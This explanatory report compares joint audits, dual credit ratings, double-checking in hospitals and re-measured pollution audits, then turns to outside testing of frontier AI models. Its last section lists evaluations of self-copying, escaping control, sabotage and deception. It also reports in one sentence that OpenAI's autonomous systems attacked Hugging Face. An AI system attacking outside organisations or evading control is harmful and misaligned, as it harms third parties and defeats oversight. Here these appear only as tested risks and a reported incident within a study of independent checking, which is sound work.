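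Velte later joined the panel of academics who advised Dijkgraaf and colleagues, and was one of five who attended a second workshop and agreed with their main conclusions. The panel advised against requiring joint audits as a way to improve the technical quality of audits. It thought joint audits might still increase outsiders' confidence in the accounts, and suggested that strengthening companies' audit committees could be a better way to improve audit quality.

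## What joint audits cost and what they do to the audit market

If a second auditor makes little difference to ordinary accounts, its cost matters more. Cost was one reason Denmark dropped its joint audit requirement, and the Big Four object to joint audits for the same reason. Supporters reply that the extra cost is small and that requiring joint audits also keeps more firms capable of auditing large groups.

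### Where the extra cost arises

A joint audit takes more work than a single one because two teams have to learn the client's business, agree on a plan and review each other's files. But they don't repeat each other's tests, so H3C expects only a limited increase in cost.

Valmore's joint audit in the earlier example took 3,000 hours. The two firms split 2,400 hours of testing, and each spent another 300 hours on tasks they could not divide. Suppose each firm spent 200 of those 300 hours learning the business and checking the final accounts, and 100 on coordination and cross-review. A lone auditor would need 2,600 hours, so a joint audit adds 400 hours, or about 15%. At €120 an hour, the fee rises from €312,000 to €360,000. Two complete audits would cost €624,000.

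H3C cites estimates that joint audits cost 10% to 30% more, which would be an extra €31,200 to €93,600 for Valmore. It considers this a fair price for better audits.

The percentage should be lower for very large groups, because testing probably grows faster than the other tasks. If Valmore needed 10 times as much testing but only three times as much of everything else, a joint audit would take 25,800 hours and a single one 24,600, a difference of 5%. Mazars (now Forvis Mazars) examined the audit budget of one company in the CAC 40, the index of France's largest listed companies, and classed only 2.95% of the budget as additional work. But Mazars decided what counted as additional. For example, it included all the cross-review of the group's consolidation but only about half the cost of the joint progress meetings.

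Fees can also rise by more than the hours do. Paul André and Alain Schatt point out in The CFO that both firms may charge as if they bore equal legal risk, even though in theory the lead firm bears more. The easiest way to make a joint audit cheaper is to skimp on cross-review. If Tessier and Roche each cut their 100 hours of coordination and cross-review to 10, the extra work would fall from 15% to about 8%, but Valmore would lose most of the benefit of having two auditors.

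### What the fee studies found

André, Schatt and their colleagues compared the fees of 210 French, 142 Italian and 279 British companies from 2007 to 2011. They used a regression, which estimates how much each characteristic of a company adds to its fee while holding the others constant. In simplified form:

log(fee) = *a* + *b* × log(company size) + other characteristics + *c* × (1 if French, 0 if not)

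If *c* is 0.30, a French company pays about 1.35 times (*e*^0.30) as much as a similar foreign one. French fees were 34.9% higher than British fees and 61.3% higher than Italian ones. The gap depended on which auditors the French company used. The table compares French companies audited by two smaller firms with foreign clients of smaller firms, and all other French companies with foreign clients of the Big Four.

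| French company's auditors | Extra cost compared with Britain | Extra cost compared with Italy |
|---|---|---|
| Two smaller firms | Just over 50% | Just over 50% |
| One Big Four firm and one smaller firm | About 25% | About 55% |
| Two Big Four firms | About 40% | About 80% |

The researchers had expected that, without the joint-audit rule, French fees would be similar to those in Italy and lower than those in Britain, where auditors face more legal risk. They therefore think the rule very likely explains why French fees were higher. But their estimates imply that British companies pay about 20% more than Italian ones, although both normally have one auditor. National differences unrelated to joint audits could also explain some of the French premium. For instance, French auditors could not sell consulting to the companies they audited, so they had less reason to offer a cheap audit to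 win other work.

Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues describe a study that matched French companies with German ones and also found higher fees in France. But Francis and colleagues found that French fees were no higher than those in other European countries.

Early studies found that Danish companies paid higher audit fees when they had two auditors. *Leaving a joint audit system* (Holm and Thinggaard, 2014) found that companies that dropped one auditor paid lower fees only in the short term, and only if one auditor had dominated the joint audit. Holm and Thinggaard think the dominant auditors had more reason to offer an initial discount, and that the savings did not reflect lasting gains in efficiency. The finding may be fragile, since Denmark has few listed companies. Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues' summary of an earlier version of the paper reports the opposite, with savings mainly at companies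 where both auditors had done a significant share of the work.

Lesage and colleagues, who also studied Denmark, found higher audit fees under joint audits but no effect on total fees, which include the auditors' other services. Some of the apparent saving from using a single auditor may have come from billing the same work as other services. Many Danish second auditors did very little, so their fees are a poor guide to what a second auditor would charge for doing half the work.

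Studies of voluntary joint audits conflict too. Zerni and colleagues found that companies in Sweden paid more for them, while Ittonen and Peni found lower fees in a sample from Denmark, Finland and Sweden. Because the companies chose their own audit arrangements, the fee differences may reflect other differences between them, such as how simple their accounts were.

Biswas and colleagues also found higher fees in France. They argue that these reflect extra effort and, if so, companies get more audit work for the higher fees. This is hard to confirm because researchers can see the fees but not the hours worked. Auditors sometimes do extra work without charging for it, and an audit firm worried about being sued may charge more without doing extra work.

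*Audit fees in the mandatory joint audit setting* (2026) covers 349 French and 48 Moroccan companies from 2014 to 2023. Both countries require joint audits, so the study cannot measure the cost of adding a second auditor, but it does show that other factors affect fees. Fees were consistently higher in France. Within France, companies with two Big Four auditors paid the most, but not significantly more than those that paired a Big Four firm with a smaller international one. The fee gaps between types of auditor pair narrowed with company size.

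### Why simple fee ratios give other answers

A simpler method is to divide a company's audit fee by its revenue. IFAC did this for European companies from 2013 to 2018 and found that French companies paid about twice as much, relative to revenue, as those in Germany, Spain and Italy. But it reported that the largest French companies paid no more, relative to revenue, than their British counterparts.

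*Implications of the CMA's Call for a Joint Audit* (2018), by the data company Audit Analytics, compares the 2017 fees of companies in the main French and British share indices, with the companies sorted into four groups by revenue.

| Revenue group | Extra cost of a joint audit |
|---|---|
| Largest companies (over €20.4 billion) | Almost none |
| Second largest | 28% |
| Third largest | About 10% |
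| Smallest (up to €2.2 billion) | 28% |

The largest companies paid €492 per million euros of revenue for a joint audit and €491 for a single one. At those rates, a company with revenue of €25 billion would pay about €12.3 million for a joint audit, €25,000 more than for a single one.

Forvis Mazars' *Audit fees benchmark of listed PIEs in the EU* (2025) is more favourable still. It states that, for listed public-interest entities (PIEs), the ratio of fees to revenue can be lower in France than in other EU countries. This seems to contradict IFAC, even though the benchmark's first edition, Mazars' *Towards a transparent audit market*, used IFAC's method and Audit Analytics' data.

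Part of the explanation could be how each publisher averages the ratios. Suppose a country has one large company with revenue of €50 billion and an audit fee of €20 million, and one small company with revenue of €100 million and a fee of €300,000. The large company pays €400 per million euros of revenue and the small one pays €3,000, so the simple average is €1,700. Dividing total fees by total revenue instead gives about €405. France has many very large groups, so the second method could make its audits look cheap.

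A ratio of fees to revenue can also give a different result from a regression, because revenue is a crude measure of how much auditing a company needs. Suppose a French supermarket chain and a British mining group each have revenue of €10 billion. With one auditor, the supermarket chain would cost €3 million to audit and the mining group, which has dozens of foreign subsidiaries, €5 million. If a second auditor adds 30%, the supermarket chain pays €3.9 million. That is €390 per million euros of revenue, compared with €500 for the mining group, so joint audits look 22% cheaper. A regression that correctly allowed for the subsidiaries would show that joint audits cost 30% more.

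The regressions are therefore better evidence, provided that they control for the right differences. They cannot fully separate the effect of the rule from the effects of everything else about France, so André's estimates are probably too high. A premium of 10% to 30% seems the best guess for most French groups, with a smaller one for the very largest. The consultancy London Economics made a similar estimate of 25% to 32% in 2012, according to Audit Analytics.

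Most of the publishers have an interest in how joint audits are judged. H3C enforced the rule, and Forvis Mazars gets work from it. IFAC represents the accountancy profession and worries that requiring more auditors would create more conflicts of interest for firms that combine auditing with consulting, which could threaten those firms. IFAC's figures for smaller companies and Forvis Mazars' figures for France each suit their publisher.

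### Whether the rule keeps more firms in the market

The second aim of joint audits is to stop a few firms from dominating the market. Arthur Andersen's collapse after Enron left only four global networks, and every witness before the House of Lords committee in 2011 feared that another might withdraw. A regulator may hesitate to impose a severe penalty on a firm that the market cannot do without.

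Large companies can also run out of auditors to choose from. At an event H3C held in 2021, one participant said HSBC was very unlikely to be able to change its auditor in Britain. The bank needed a firm with offices around the world, and the other Big Four firms were ineligible because they sold it advice.

The French market is less concentrated than the British one, as figures from H2A and the FRC's *Audit market and competition developments* (2025) show.

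| | France, 2024 | Britain, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Big Four's share of audit fees from public-interest entities | At most 73.8% | About 91% |
| Share of the largest firm outside the Big Four | At least 14.6% | About 4% |
| Firms auditing the very largest companies | 6 (CAC 40) | 5 (FTSE 100) |
| Auditors with at least one public-interest client | 219 | 40 |

(The first two French figures are limits because H2A reports that the five largest networks have 88.4% of the fees between them, and that the smallest of the five has 14.6%. The British totals include some subsidiaries that the French ones leave out.)

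France's main advantage is a fifth firm roughly the same size as the other four. Many of the 219 auditors audit only small mutual insurers, so that total overstates France's advantage below the top five. All 35 French companies in the CAC 40 use at least one of the five largest networks. In the wider SBF 120 index, 83 of the 114 French companies (73%) took both auditors from those five in 2024, down from 81% in 2021.

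A fifth large audit firm does not necessarily give a company more choice. A British company audited by one of the Big Four can switch to the other three. A French company audited by two of the five large networks also has only three left, and it may have hired some of those as consultants.

H2A credits the joint-audit rule with helping to keep more firms in the market, and some evidence supports this. In 1993, about 20 of the 100 largest French companies had two auditors from the same network. When France banned the practice, some of those appointments went to smaller firms. Among the European countries in one study, concentration fell significantly after Andersen's collapse only in France and Denmark, which both required joint audits at the time. After Denmark dropped the rule, the Big Four's share there rose.

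None of this isolates the effect of the rule. Danish firms were also merging, and Mazars might have grown large in its home market anyway. British firms outside the Big Four increased their share of public-interest audits from 22% in 2020 to 40% in 2024 without any joint-audit rule, although most of these audits were small. As of 2013, Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues knew of no study that had tested the link between joint audits, concentration and its effects on cost and quality. The rule probably did help a fifth French firm to grow, since every large group must appoint a second auditor. But that auditor does not have to be a smaller firm, and H2A still has to urge the largest companies to consider one.

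### Britain's abandoned proposals

Britain considered a stricter rule than France's. After the construction company Carillion collapsed in January 2018, the Competition and Markets Authority proposed joint audits for the FTSE 350, an index of large listed companies. At least one of the two auditors would have to come from outside the Big Four, according to Clifford Chance's *CMA proposals to reform the statutory audit market* (2019). The authority's chairman, Andrew Tyrie, told the government in *Letter from Andrew Tyrie to Greg Clark* (2019) that this would improve quality by giving smaller firms more capacity and companies more choice.

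Reserving a place for smaller firms would have dealt with the main gap in the French rule. It would also have forced companies to use the mixed pairs that produce weaker evidence in Deng and colleagues' model.

The government turned instead to "managed shared audit", in which a smaller firm would audit some of a group's subsidiaries while a Big Four firm kept responsibility for the opinion on the whole group. This would give smaller firms experience, but it would protect less against capture than a joint audit, because a company would still have to persuade only one firm to sign the group's accounts.

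The government shelved its audit reform bill in November 2023, and the next government revived it in 2024, according to City AM's *Labour scraps Audit Reform Bill to ‘avoid’ costs on firms*. Mondaq's *Update on the Audit Reform and Corporate Governance Bill* reports that ministers then ruled out both compulsory shared audits and a cap on the Big Four's market share. By early 2026, the idea of shared audits had "long since faded from discussion", Hinks writes in *Government reneges on audit reform*.

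On 20 January 2026 the government scrapped the whole bill. ICAEW's *Government abandons Audit Reform Bill* (2026) reports that the government wanted to spare large companies significant new costs, and that the minister, Blair McDougall, thought audits had improved since Carillion. Biswas and colleagues' study had appeared online four days before the decision. It was designed to estimate the effects of the joint-audit proposal, and its findings were broadly favourable.

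McDougall still promised to put the FRC on a proper statutory footing when Parliament has time. In December 2025 the FRC had no specific powers over competition. The Big Four earned 98% of FTSE 350 audit fees in 2024, and all 29 companies in the index that changed auditor that year moved from one Big Four firm to another.

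## Whether two checkers fail together

Suppose Tessier misses an error in Valmore's accounts because Tessier's partner has grown too friendly with the finance director. Roche has no such friendship and will probably find the error. But if Valmore has forged the invoices, both firms may accept them, and Roche adds little. Roche could also miss an error it would otherwise have found because it was relying on Tessier.

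Researchers cannot use average figures for audit quality to tell these explanations apart, but they can sometimes use individual failures or experiments with planted errors. Individual failures show what can happen but not how often, because companies that quietly back down when their second auditor objects never make the news, nor do errors that both auditors miss for good. Experiments can measure how often checkers fail, but the participants usually have much less at stake than real auditors.

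### The two successes that France's regulator cites

In 2001 Vivendi Universal transferred its stake in the broadcaster BSkyB to Deutsche Bank but remained exposed to the share price. *Le Monde* reported in July 2002 that Vivendi had wanted to record a profit of about €1.5 billion on the deal, and that the stock market regulator had prevented it. Salustro Reydel spoke up about this transaction, while Arthur Andersen stayed silent.

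Both firms audited the same company and could examine the same deal, so they probably differed in judgement or willingness to object. Whatever kept Andersen quiet did not affect Salustro Reydel. Salustro Reydel alone would have been enough, but nobody could have known that in advance, which is a good reason to have two auditors.

The case of the perfume retailer Marionnaud is much weaker evidence. H3C mentions it only in a footnote and does not explain which firm found what. The discovery might have come from cross-review, a newly appointed firm or an open disagreement, and each would support a different version of the rule.

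H3C also argued in 2022 that no major listed French company had gone bankrupt because of fraud. The next case is consistent with that claim only because the company was not listed.

### William Saurin: forged bills and a friendly auditor

William Saurin, a maker of tinned meals, belonged to Agripole, a food group with about 2,500 employees and annual sales of around €800 million. One woman owned and ran the group until she died on 30 November 2016. Soon afterwards, its managers told the auditors about frauds worth nearly €240 million in the customer accounts and in advance payments for supplies, according to H3C's *Rapporteur général contre MM. Gravier, Krief, Sardet, Schwaller et Tamet*. The group's main companies were in insolvency proceedings within months.

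H3C investigated the audits of 11 companies, with about 95% of the group's sales, for the years 2012 to 2015. It lists these auditors:

| Company | Auditors |
|---|---|
| Agripole, the parent | Mazars, with the small firm Michel Tamet et associés until 2014 and PwC for 2015 |
| Madrange, Géo and Financière Turenne Lafayette | Mazars and PwC |
| William Saurin and five others | Mazars |
| Les Salaisons de l'Arrée | One individual auditor |

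Bloomberg's *Accounting Woes Spread to France as Mazars, PwC Hit by Fines* (2021) describes a fraud in which fake bills inflated a group's revenue. The group's managers knew about the fraud, but the auditors maintain that they themselves did not. Mazars said it was the victim of an "extremely sophisticated fraud", and the judges running a separate criminal investigation granted it victim status. On this account, both firms failed for the same reason, because a good forgery can fool two auditors as easily as one.

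H3C did not accept this as an excuse. In February 2021 it sanctioned four firms and five individuals. According to H3C's *La formation restreinte du Haut conseil du commissariat aux comptes sanctionne neuf* (2021), the main charge was that they had issued opinions without enough evidence, and that most of them were also wrong. An auditor who has too little evidence has failed, whether or not the client's documents are genuine.

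Another cause affected only Mazars. The charges describe an exchange of gifts and "bonds of affection" between the owner, the Mazars partner who signed the accounts and the partner's daughters, from 2011 until shortly before the owner's death. The partner was also accused of giving the owner legal and financial advice in 2016 while he was auditing Agripole. H3C struck him off and, in its summary, attributed the conflict of interest to him alone, so this was the kind of capture through familiarity that an unattached second auditor should correct.

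Yet no second auditor did. One possible reason is that the audits were partly joint in name only. H3C accused Mazars of failing to share the work evenly or examine the accounts jointly at Agripole, Madrange and Géo. At the parent company, Mazars' partner until 2014 was a small firm whose president H3C also struck off. Seven of the 11 companies had no second auditor on H3C's list, so a second firm might have seen a false invoice from one of them only as a small part of a large total in the group accounts.

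PwC's failure is harder to explain this way. It was a large firm, it had audited Madrange since 1996, and H3C did not accuse it of being close to the owner. H3C reprimanded PwC and fined it €50,000, compared with €400,000 for Mazars. The fines are a poor measure of blame, because the law allowed them only for conduct after mid-June 2016. A capable and apparently independent firm can therefore miss what its captured partner misses, especially if both look at the same forged papers.

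Mazars said it would appeal. In 2023, the Conseil d'État ruled that a joint auditor cannot ignore the checks behind a report it signs. That ruling seems to come from this case because, according to H2A's digest of rulings, the investigation behind it began with a letter from the president of the CNCC about a group's accounts, as this one did.

### Banque Bami: the reviewer who finished too late

RSM Paris and a smaller firm, Saint-Honoré BK&A, were the joint auditors of Banque Michel Inchauspé (Bami), a family bank in the French Basque Country, for 2018 and 2019. RSM audited accounts that made up 97% of the bank's assets and 99% of its liabilities, while Saint-Honoré's main task was to review that work, according to H2A's *Décision de la Commission des sanctions* (2026). Each firm also had a partner outside the audit team who was supposed to carry out an independent review, which brought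 the intended number of checks to four.

On 20 February 2026 the sanctions panel penalised both firms, the two signing partners and the two independent reviewers. H2A's *La Commission des sanctions de la Haute autorité de l’audit sanctionne deux* (2026) lists backdated reports, working papers changed after the reports came out, and cross-reviews that both firms finished too late. Nobody could establish that the independent reviews took place in time either. RSM received a fine of €800,000 and a suspended two-year ban, and Saint-Honoré a fine of €250,000 and a suspended one-year ban. Robert (2026) reports in *Banque Bami* that the fines totalled €1.43 million and that the penalties were the heaviest the authority has ever imposed. The auditors are appealing to the Conseil d'État.

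Both firms dated their reports on the 2019 accounts 13 May 2020. According to the charges, they received the final accounts only on 18 May and had still not signed the reports on 19 May. 13 May was exactly 15 days before the shareholders' meeting, and the gap was also 15 days the year before. French companies generally have to make such documents available to shareholders 15 days before they meet, so both firms may have been under pressure from the same routine deadline.

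The most serious allegation, that RSM changed its files to deceive the investigators, is disputed. An expert appointed during the proceedings found 56 RSM files in their original formats with last-modified dates after the regulator's request for them had arrived, but none among Saint-Honoré's. Experts hired by the two firms replied that saving or synchronising a file can change its date without changing its contents. The panel was unconvinced, because automatic changes should have affected far more of the files. The evidence that the cross-review was late also includes Saint-Honoré's own questionnaire for 2018, which has a last-modified date of 7 June 2019, a month after the firm had signed.

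The case does not establish that both auditors missed a particular error. The fault was that neither could prove it had enough evidence to approve the accounts. Still, it is a clear example of how little a reviewer adds by signing first and finishing the review later. The charges against the two firms did not include an unbalanced division of work, even with 97% of the assets on one side. (The French thresholds apply to hours and fees, so the figure is not a breach in itself.)

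Neither auditor exposed the other. The investigation began when the bank's former deputy head of accounting complained to the regulator, and it widened after an anonymous email accused RSM of altering its files. The auditors' lawyers pointed out that a court had convicted the former employee of trying to blackmail the bank. The conviction is a fair reason to distrust the complaint, but it does not explain the dates in the audit files. Robert also reports that RSM and Saint-Honoré have shareholders in common. The charges did not include this, but if the link existed at the time of the audits, there would be reason to doubt that Bami had two separate auditors.

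### What the other French rulings add

H2A's digest of disciplinary rulings from 2021 to June 2026 includes two cases from 2023 in which joint auditors had ownership ties. In one, they were partners in the same company. With such ties, pressure on one auditor could easily affect the other.

In another case, having a second auditor seems to have contributed to the failure. In November 2024 the panel sanctioned an auditor who could not show any work of his own on a group's consolidated accounts. He had relied entirely on the audits of the individual companies and on his joint auditor's work. The economic models predict this kind of free-riding. It differs from a common-cause failure because the same auditor working alone would have had no joint auditor to rely on.

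The French cases make it fairly clear that when a second auditor failed, it had often done too little checking to count as a second opinion. They don't show that joint audits usually fail, because a digest of sanctions contains only failures. A comparable collection of sole auditors' mistakes would also be long.

### Two ratings for the same debt

Rating agencies are a better test of what happens when each checker does its own analysis. They grade debt by how likely investors are to be repaid, with AAA as the top grade. The issuer, which sells the debt, usually chooses and pays the agencies.

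The conflict of interest is particularly strong in structured finance, where a bank pools many loans and sells claims on them in slices. If the safest slice of a €100 million mortgage pool is €80 million, investors in that slice lose nothing until losses on the pool exceed €20 million. The bank gets a better price for AAA debt, so it wants the rating agency to rate as large a slice as possible AAA.

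Since June 2013, European Union Regulation 462/2013 has required issuers of structured finance to hire at least two credit rating agencies. The agencies must rate the debt independently. They cannot belong to the same group, own shares in each other or have board members in common. An issuer must also consider hiring an agency with no more than 10% of the market, and must record its decision if it doesn't hire one. But the issuer still chooses and pays the agencies.

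This gives more redundancy than a French joint audit, because both agencies assess the whole deal and publish separate grades. It can also limit opinion shopping. Suppose three agencies each have an independent 0.3 chance of being willing to inflate a grade. If the issuer can sound out all three and needs only one, its chance of success is 0.66. If it needs two, the chance falls to 0.22. If somebody else picked two agencies at random, the chance that both would be willing to inflate is 0.09. The two-agency rule removes much of the benefit of opinion shopping, but letting the issuer choose the agencies still more than doubles the risk compared with random selection.

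The calculation leaves out "catering", in which an agency lowers its standards to win business. The presence of a second agency can give the first a reason to do this. Suppose one agency's model allows an €80 million AAA slice in the example above, while another's allows €75 million. The bank needs both to agree on €80 million, so the stricter agency has to loosen its standards or risk losing the client.

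This seems to have happened before the 2008 financial crisis. In *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013) studied collateralised debt obligations, which are slices of pools made up largely of other debt. They found that agencies adjusted their results upwards, beyond what their own models supported, when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient. Investors paid extra for slices that both Moody's and S&P rated AAA, yet those slices defaulted more often than slices that only one agency had rated.

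Other studies are more favorable to requiring a second rating. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, found that slices with a single rating were more likely to be downgraded, and were downgraded further. He, Qian and Strahan (2016), in *Does the Market Understand Rating Shopping?*, found that among mortgage-backed securities rated below AAA, those with one rating had higher losses than those with several. The most likely reason is that some issuers had asked a second agency, disliked its rating and published only the first. A rule requiring two ratings would have made that harder.

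These results can be reconciled. A second rating probably exposed some deals that only one agency was willing to overrate, but it helped little where the agencies made the same mistake. They had underestimated how far American house prices could fall and how many borrowers would default together, and they generally accepted the issuer's loan data. *The Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011), by an official US commission, states that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated AAA in 2006 were later downgraded. Another agency with the same assumptions and data could not have prevented many of those downgrades.

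More competition did not help in corporate bonds either. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that as the agency Fitch gained market share, the grades from Moody's and S&P rose and became worse at predicting defaults. They studied competition rather than compulsory second ratings, but the agencies face similar pressure in both cases.

All this evidence predates the EU rule, and most of it is American. It tests the arrangement that the rule adopted, not the rule itself, and agencies may behave better now that regulators supervise them more closely. But it does show that separate analysis and separate publication are not enough when the client can reward the more lenient checker.

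### Experiments in which people check in pairs

Cymek (2018), in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, had people oversee an automated process either alone or with a partner responsible for the same checks. Those with a partner checked less often and detected fewer of the automation's failures, and the pairs did no better than people working alone. Participants in the experiment had no client to please, so their loss of effort must have had another cause.

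A later experiment gives an idea of the size of the loss. In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch asked 42 people to search images of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone, and half were told that a robot had already inspected the boards. The robot was reliable at first but later missed five defects. People working alone found an average of 4.2 of these, and people working after the robot found 3.3. Both groups spent about the same time looking, so the second group seems to have paid less attention without noticing it.

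Those averages correspond to detection rates of 84% and 66%. If the person's rate always fell to 66%, the robot would have to catch more than 53% of all defects for the pair to do better than the person alone. Most useful checkers could do that. But a more reliable partner may also make people more complacent, and the study was too small to measure this.

People can also leave the reporting to others. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) put students in separate rooms to talk over an intercom. The students then heard what seemed to be another student having a seizure, which was actually a recording. Among students who thought they were the only listener, 85% reported the seizure before it ended. This fell to 62% with one other apparent listener and to 31% with four.

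If each listener in a real group made this same decision independently, the chance that at least one would report the seizure would be 86% with two listeners and 84% with five. The extra listeners would therefore make almost no difference to the victim's safety. An evaluator who reports a fault may face more serious consequences than these students did, but it also has a professional duty to report.

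### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals provide better evidence, because nurses often have to double-check drugs as part of their real work. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 13 studies, only three of them of good quality. One of the three found fewer errors with double-checking, another found no link between double-checking and errors, and the third reported only how often nurses followed the rule. None of the 13 measured whether double-checking reduced harm to patients.

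This looks like little benefit for so much of nurses' time, but hospitals use "double-check" to mean two different things. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the dose without knowing the first nurse's answer. In a "primed" check, the first nurse shares the answer, perhaps by asking "This is 5 milligrams, isn't it?"

Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021) found that nearly all the checks were of the second type. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, they watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to children in hospital. The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses:

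| What the nurses did | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent double-check | 36 | 1% |
| Primed double-check | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete or no double-check | 231 | 6.5% |

For these doses, double-checking had no significant link with errors. This result provides very little evidence about independent checks, because there were only 36 of them. When nurses double-checked a dose without being required to, the odds of an error were about 29% lower. The nurses may have taken a check more seriously when they had chosen to do it, but they may also have chosen to double-check when they were being careful in other ways.

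*A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors* (Douglass et al., 2018) had more encouraging results. It compared nurses checking alone with nurses checking in pairs in 42 simulated emergencies, using two planted errors. When a vial contained the wrong drug, 54% of single nurses and 100% of pairs detected the error. When the dose was wrong for the patient's weight, 9% of single nurses and 33% of pairs detected it.

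If two nurses each had a 54% chance of finding the wrong vial and failed independently, at least one would find it 79% of the time. For the wrong dose, the figure would be 17%. The pairs did better than this on both errors, so there was no sign that they had relaxed. But with only about 20 simulations in each group, the estimates are very uncertain, and the result for the dose could be due to chance. The nurses also knew they were in a study, and two-thirds of the pairs still missed the wrong dose. Most single nurses missed it too, which suggests that the error was hard for everyone to spot and that a third nurse might not have helped much.

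### Repeating the measurement in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires some factories to have their pollution measured by private auditors. The factories used to choose and pay these auditors, much as companies in France choose theirs. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial of a different system at 473 factories.

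The researchers sent independent engineers to repeat some of the auditors' readings at the same factories. Under the ordinary system, auditors had reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (fine particles in smoke). The repeated readings showed that 59% did. Many auditors had reported values just below the limit, which is hard to explain as honest error.

Auditors in the new system knew that somebody might repeat their readings. They were about 80% less likely than auditors in the old system to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution. The same audit firms reported more accurately under the new system than under the old one, so the new system was not simply attracting more honest people.

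The re-checks were one of several changes in the trial, which also assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and rewarded them for accuracy in the second year. We therefore can't credit all of this to the re-checks, or tell how much they would have achieved while factories still picked their own auditors. But they were clearly good at revealing false readings, and the rewards for accuracy would have been impossible without them.

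The re-checks also differed from French cross-review in that the engineers measured the smoke again rather than judging whether the auditor's file looked convincing. This probably mattered, because a forged reading can make a file look perfect but cannot affect a new measurement.

### When the second checker added something

A second checker was most useful when it gathered its own evidence. The engineers in Gujarat did this, while Saint-Honoré mainly reviewed RSM's work and finished that review after signing. The hospital studies suggest that a second checker should also reach its own answer before hearing the first checker's, though the evidence for independent double-checks is thin.

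Gathering evidence separately offers little protection if it all comes from the same unreliable source. Rating agencies ran their own models on the issuers' data, and two audit firms at Agripole faced the same forged bills. In the earlier common-cause formula, this is the part of the risk that adding checkers does not reduce. Reducing it requires a source the client does not control, such as a customer who can confirm an invoice or a second measurement at the chimney.

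The second checker must also be able to disagree without losing work to a more lenient rival. A regulator backed Salustro Reydel, but the rating agencies often had a competitor ready to accept the deal, and they gave in. Independence from the client's rewards may be the hardest of these conditions to provide, because Vivendi, the bond issuers and the French food group all chose their own checkers. Somebody else chose them only in Gujarat.

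## Who tests frontier AI models now, and how much the tests overlap

Frontier developers choose most of their outside evaluators, though governments have supplied a few. Several organisations may test the same model in the same month, but they often test different things.

### How GPT-5 came to have nine outside testers

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it in March 2023, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. METR, then a team within another nonprofit, became a separate organisation later that year.

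Governments soon began testing too. The American and British AI safety institutes both tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024. Their joint report covered four subjects: biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and the model's safeguards (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Each institute ran its own tests, which gave more redundancy than a French joint audit wherever both tested the same subject.

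By August 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 had nine outside testers. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, lists what each one covered, and the table below arranges that list by subject. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the new name of the US AI Safety Institute. Microsoft does not count as independent here because it is OpenAI's largest investor.

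| Subject | Outside testers | Independent testers |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | SecureBio, CAISI, UK AISI | 3 |
| Chemical weapons | CAISI, UK AISI | 2 |
| Cyberattacks | Pattern Labs, CAISI, UK AISI | 3 |
| Ways round the model's safeguards | Gray Swan, FAR.AI, CAISI, UK AISI | 4 |
| Automating AI research | METR | 1 |
| Copying itself and escaping control | METR | 1 |
| Sabotage | METR | 1 |
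| Covert and deceptive actions | Apollo Research | 1 |
| Offensive content and psychological harm | Microsoft | 0 |

Four of the nine subjects were each covered by two or more independent bodies. The count depends on how the subjects are divided, and would be five out of eight if sabotage and deception were a single subject. It is also an upper limit on redundancy, because two organisations can both study cyberattacks without giving the model similar tasks.

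Most of the overlap came from the two governments. Without them, only the safeguards would have had two independent testers, and chemical weapons would have had none. Most of the subjects with a single tester concerned misbehavior by the model itself. If METR's test of AI research had contained a bug like the one in Ash's scoring program, none of the other eight testers' work would have exposed it.

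Sometimes repeating a test is impractical. In the same month, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download and retrain. To find out how dangerous a malicious user could make them, OpenAI retrained them itself. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), published by OpenAI, explains that few outsiders had the infrastructure or expertise to do the same, so OpenAI asked assessors to review its methods and results. The assessors recommended changes, and OpenAI adopted some of them. They were in the same position as Birch when it only reads Ash's finished report.

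### The agreements and pledges of 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI, a government body, signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements cover tests before and after release, and developers may provide versions with reduced or no safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. CAISI already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from August 2024, so it now has agreements with five major developers. MeriTalk reports that it has since renegotiated the two earlier ones. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, according to Forbes' *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington* (2026).

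The push for embedded evaluators came in September, after news that OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In an essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked every frontier company to give "ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded third-party evaluators". Anthropic adopted the pledge at once, and Gyges (2026) quotes it in full in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* A company could keep the pledge with one team from one organisation. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise on 12 September, and the AI Evaluator Forum's letter cites further calls for embedding from Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft.

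At the end of the month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, is more critical and sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

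The companies have since agreed to a timetable for the accord, under which they would hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, with dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

### Anthropic's three evaluators

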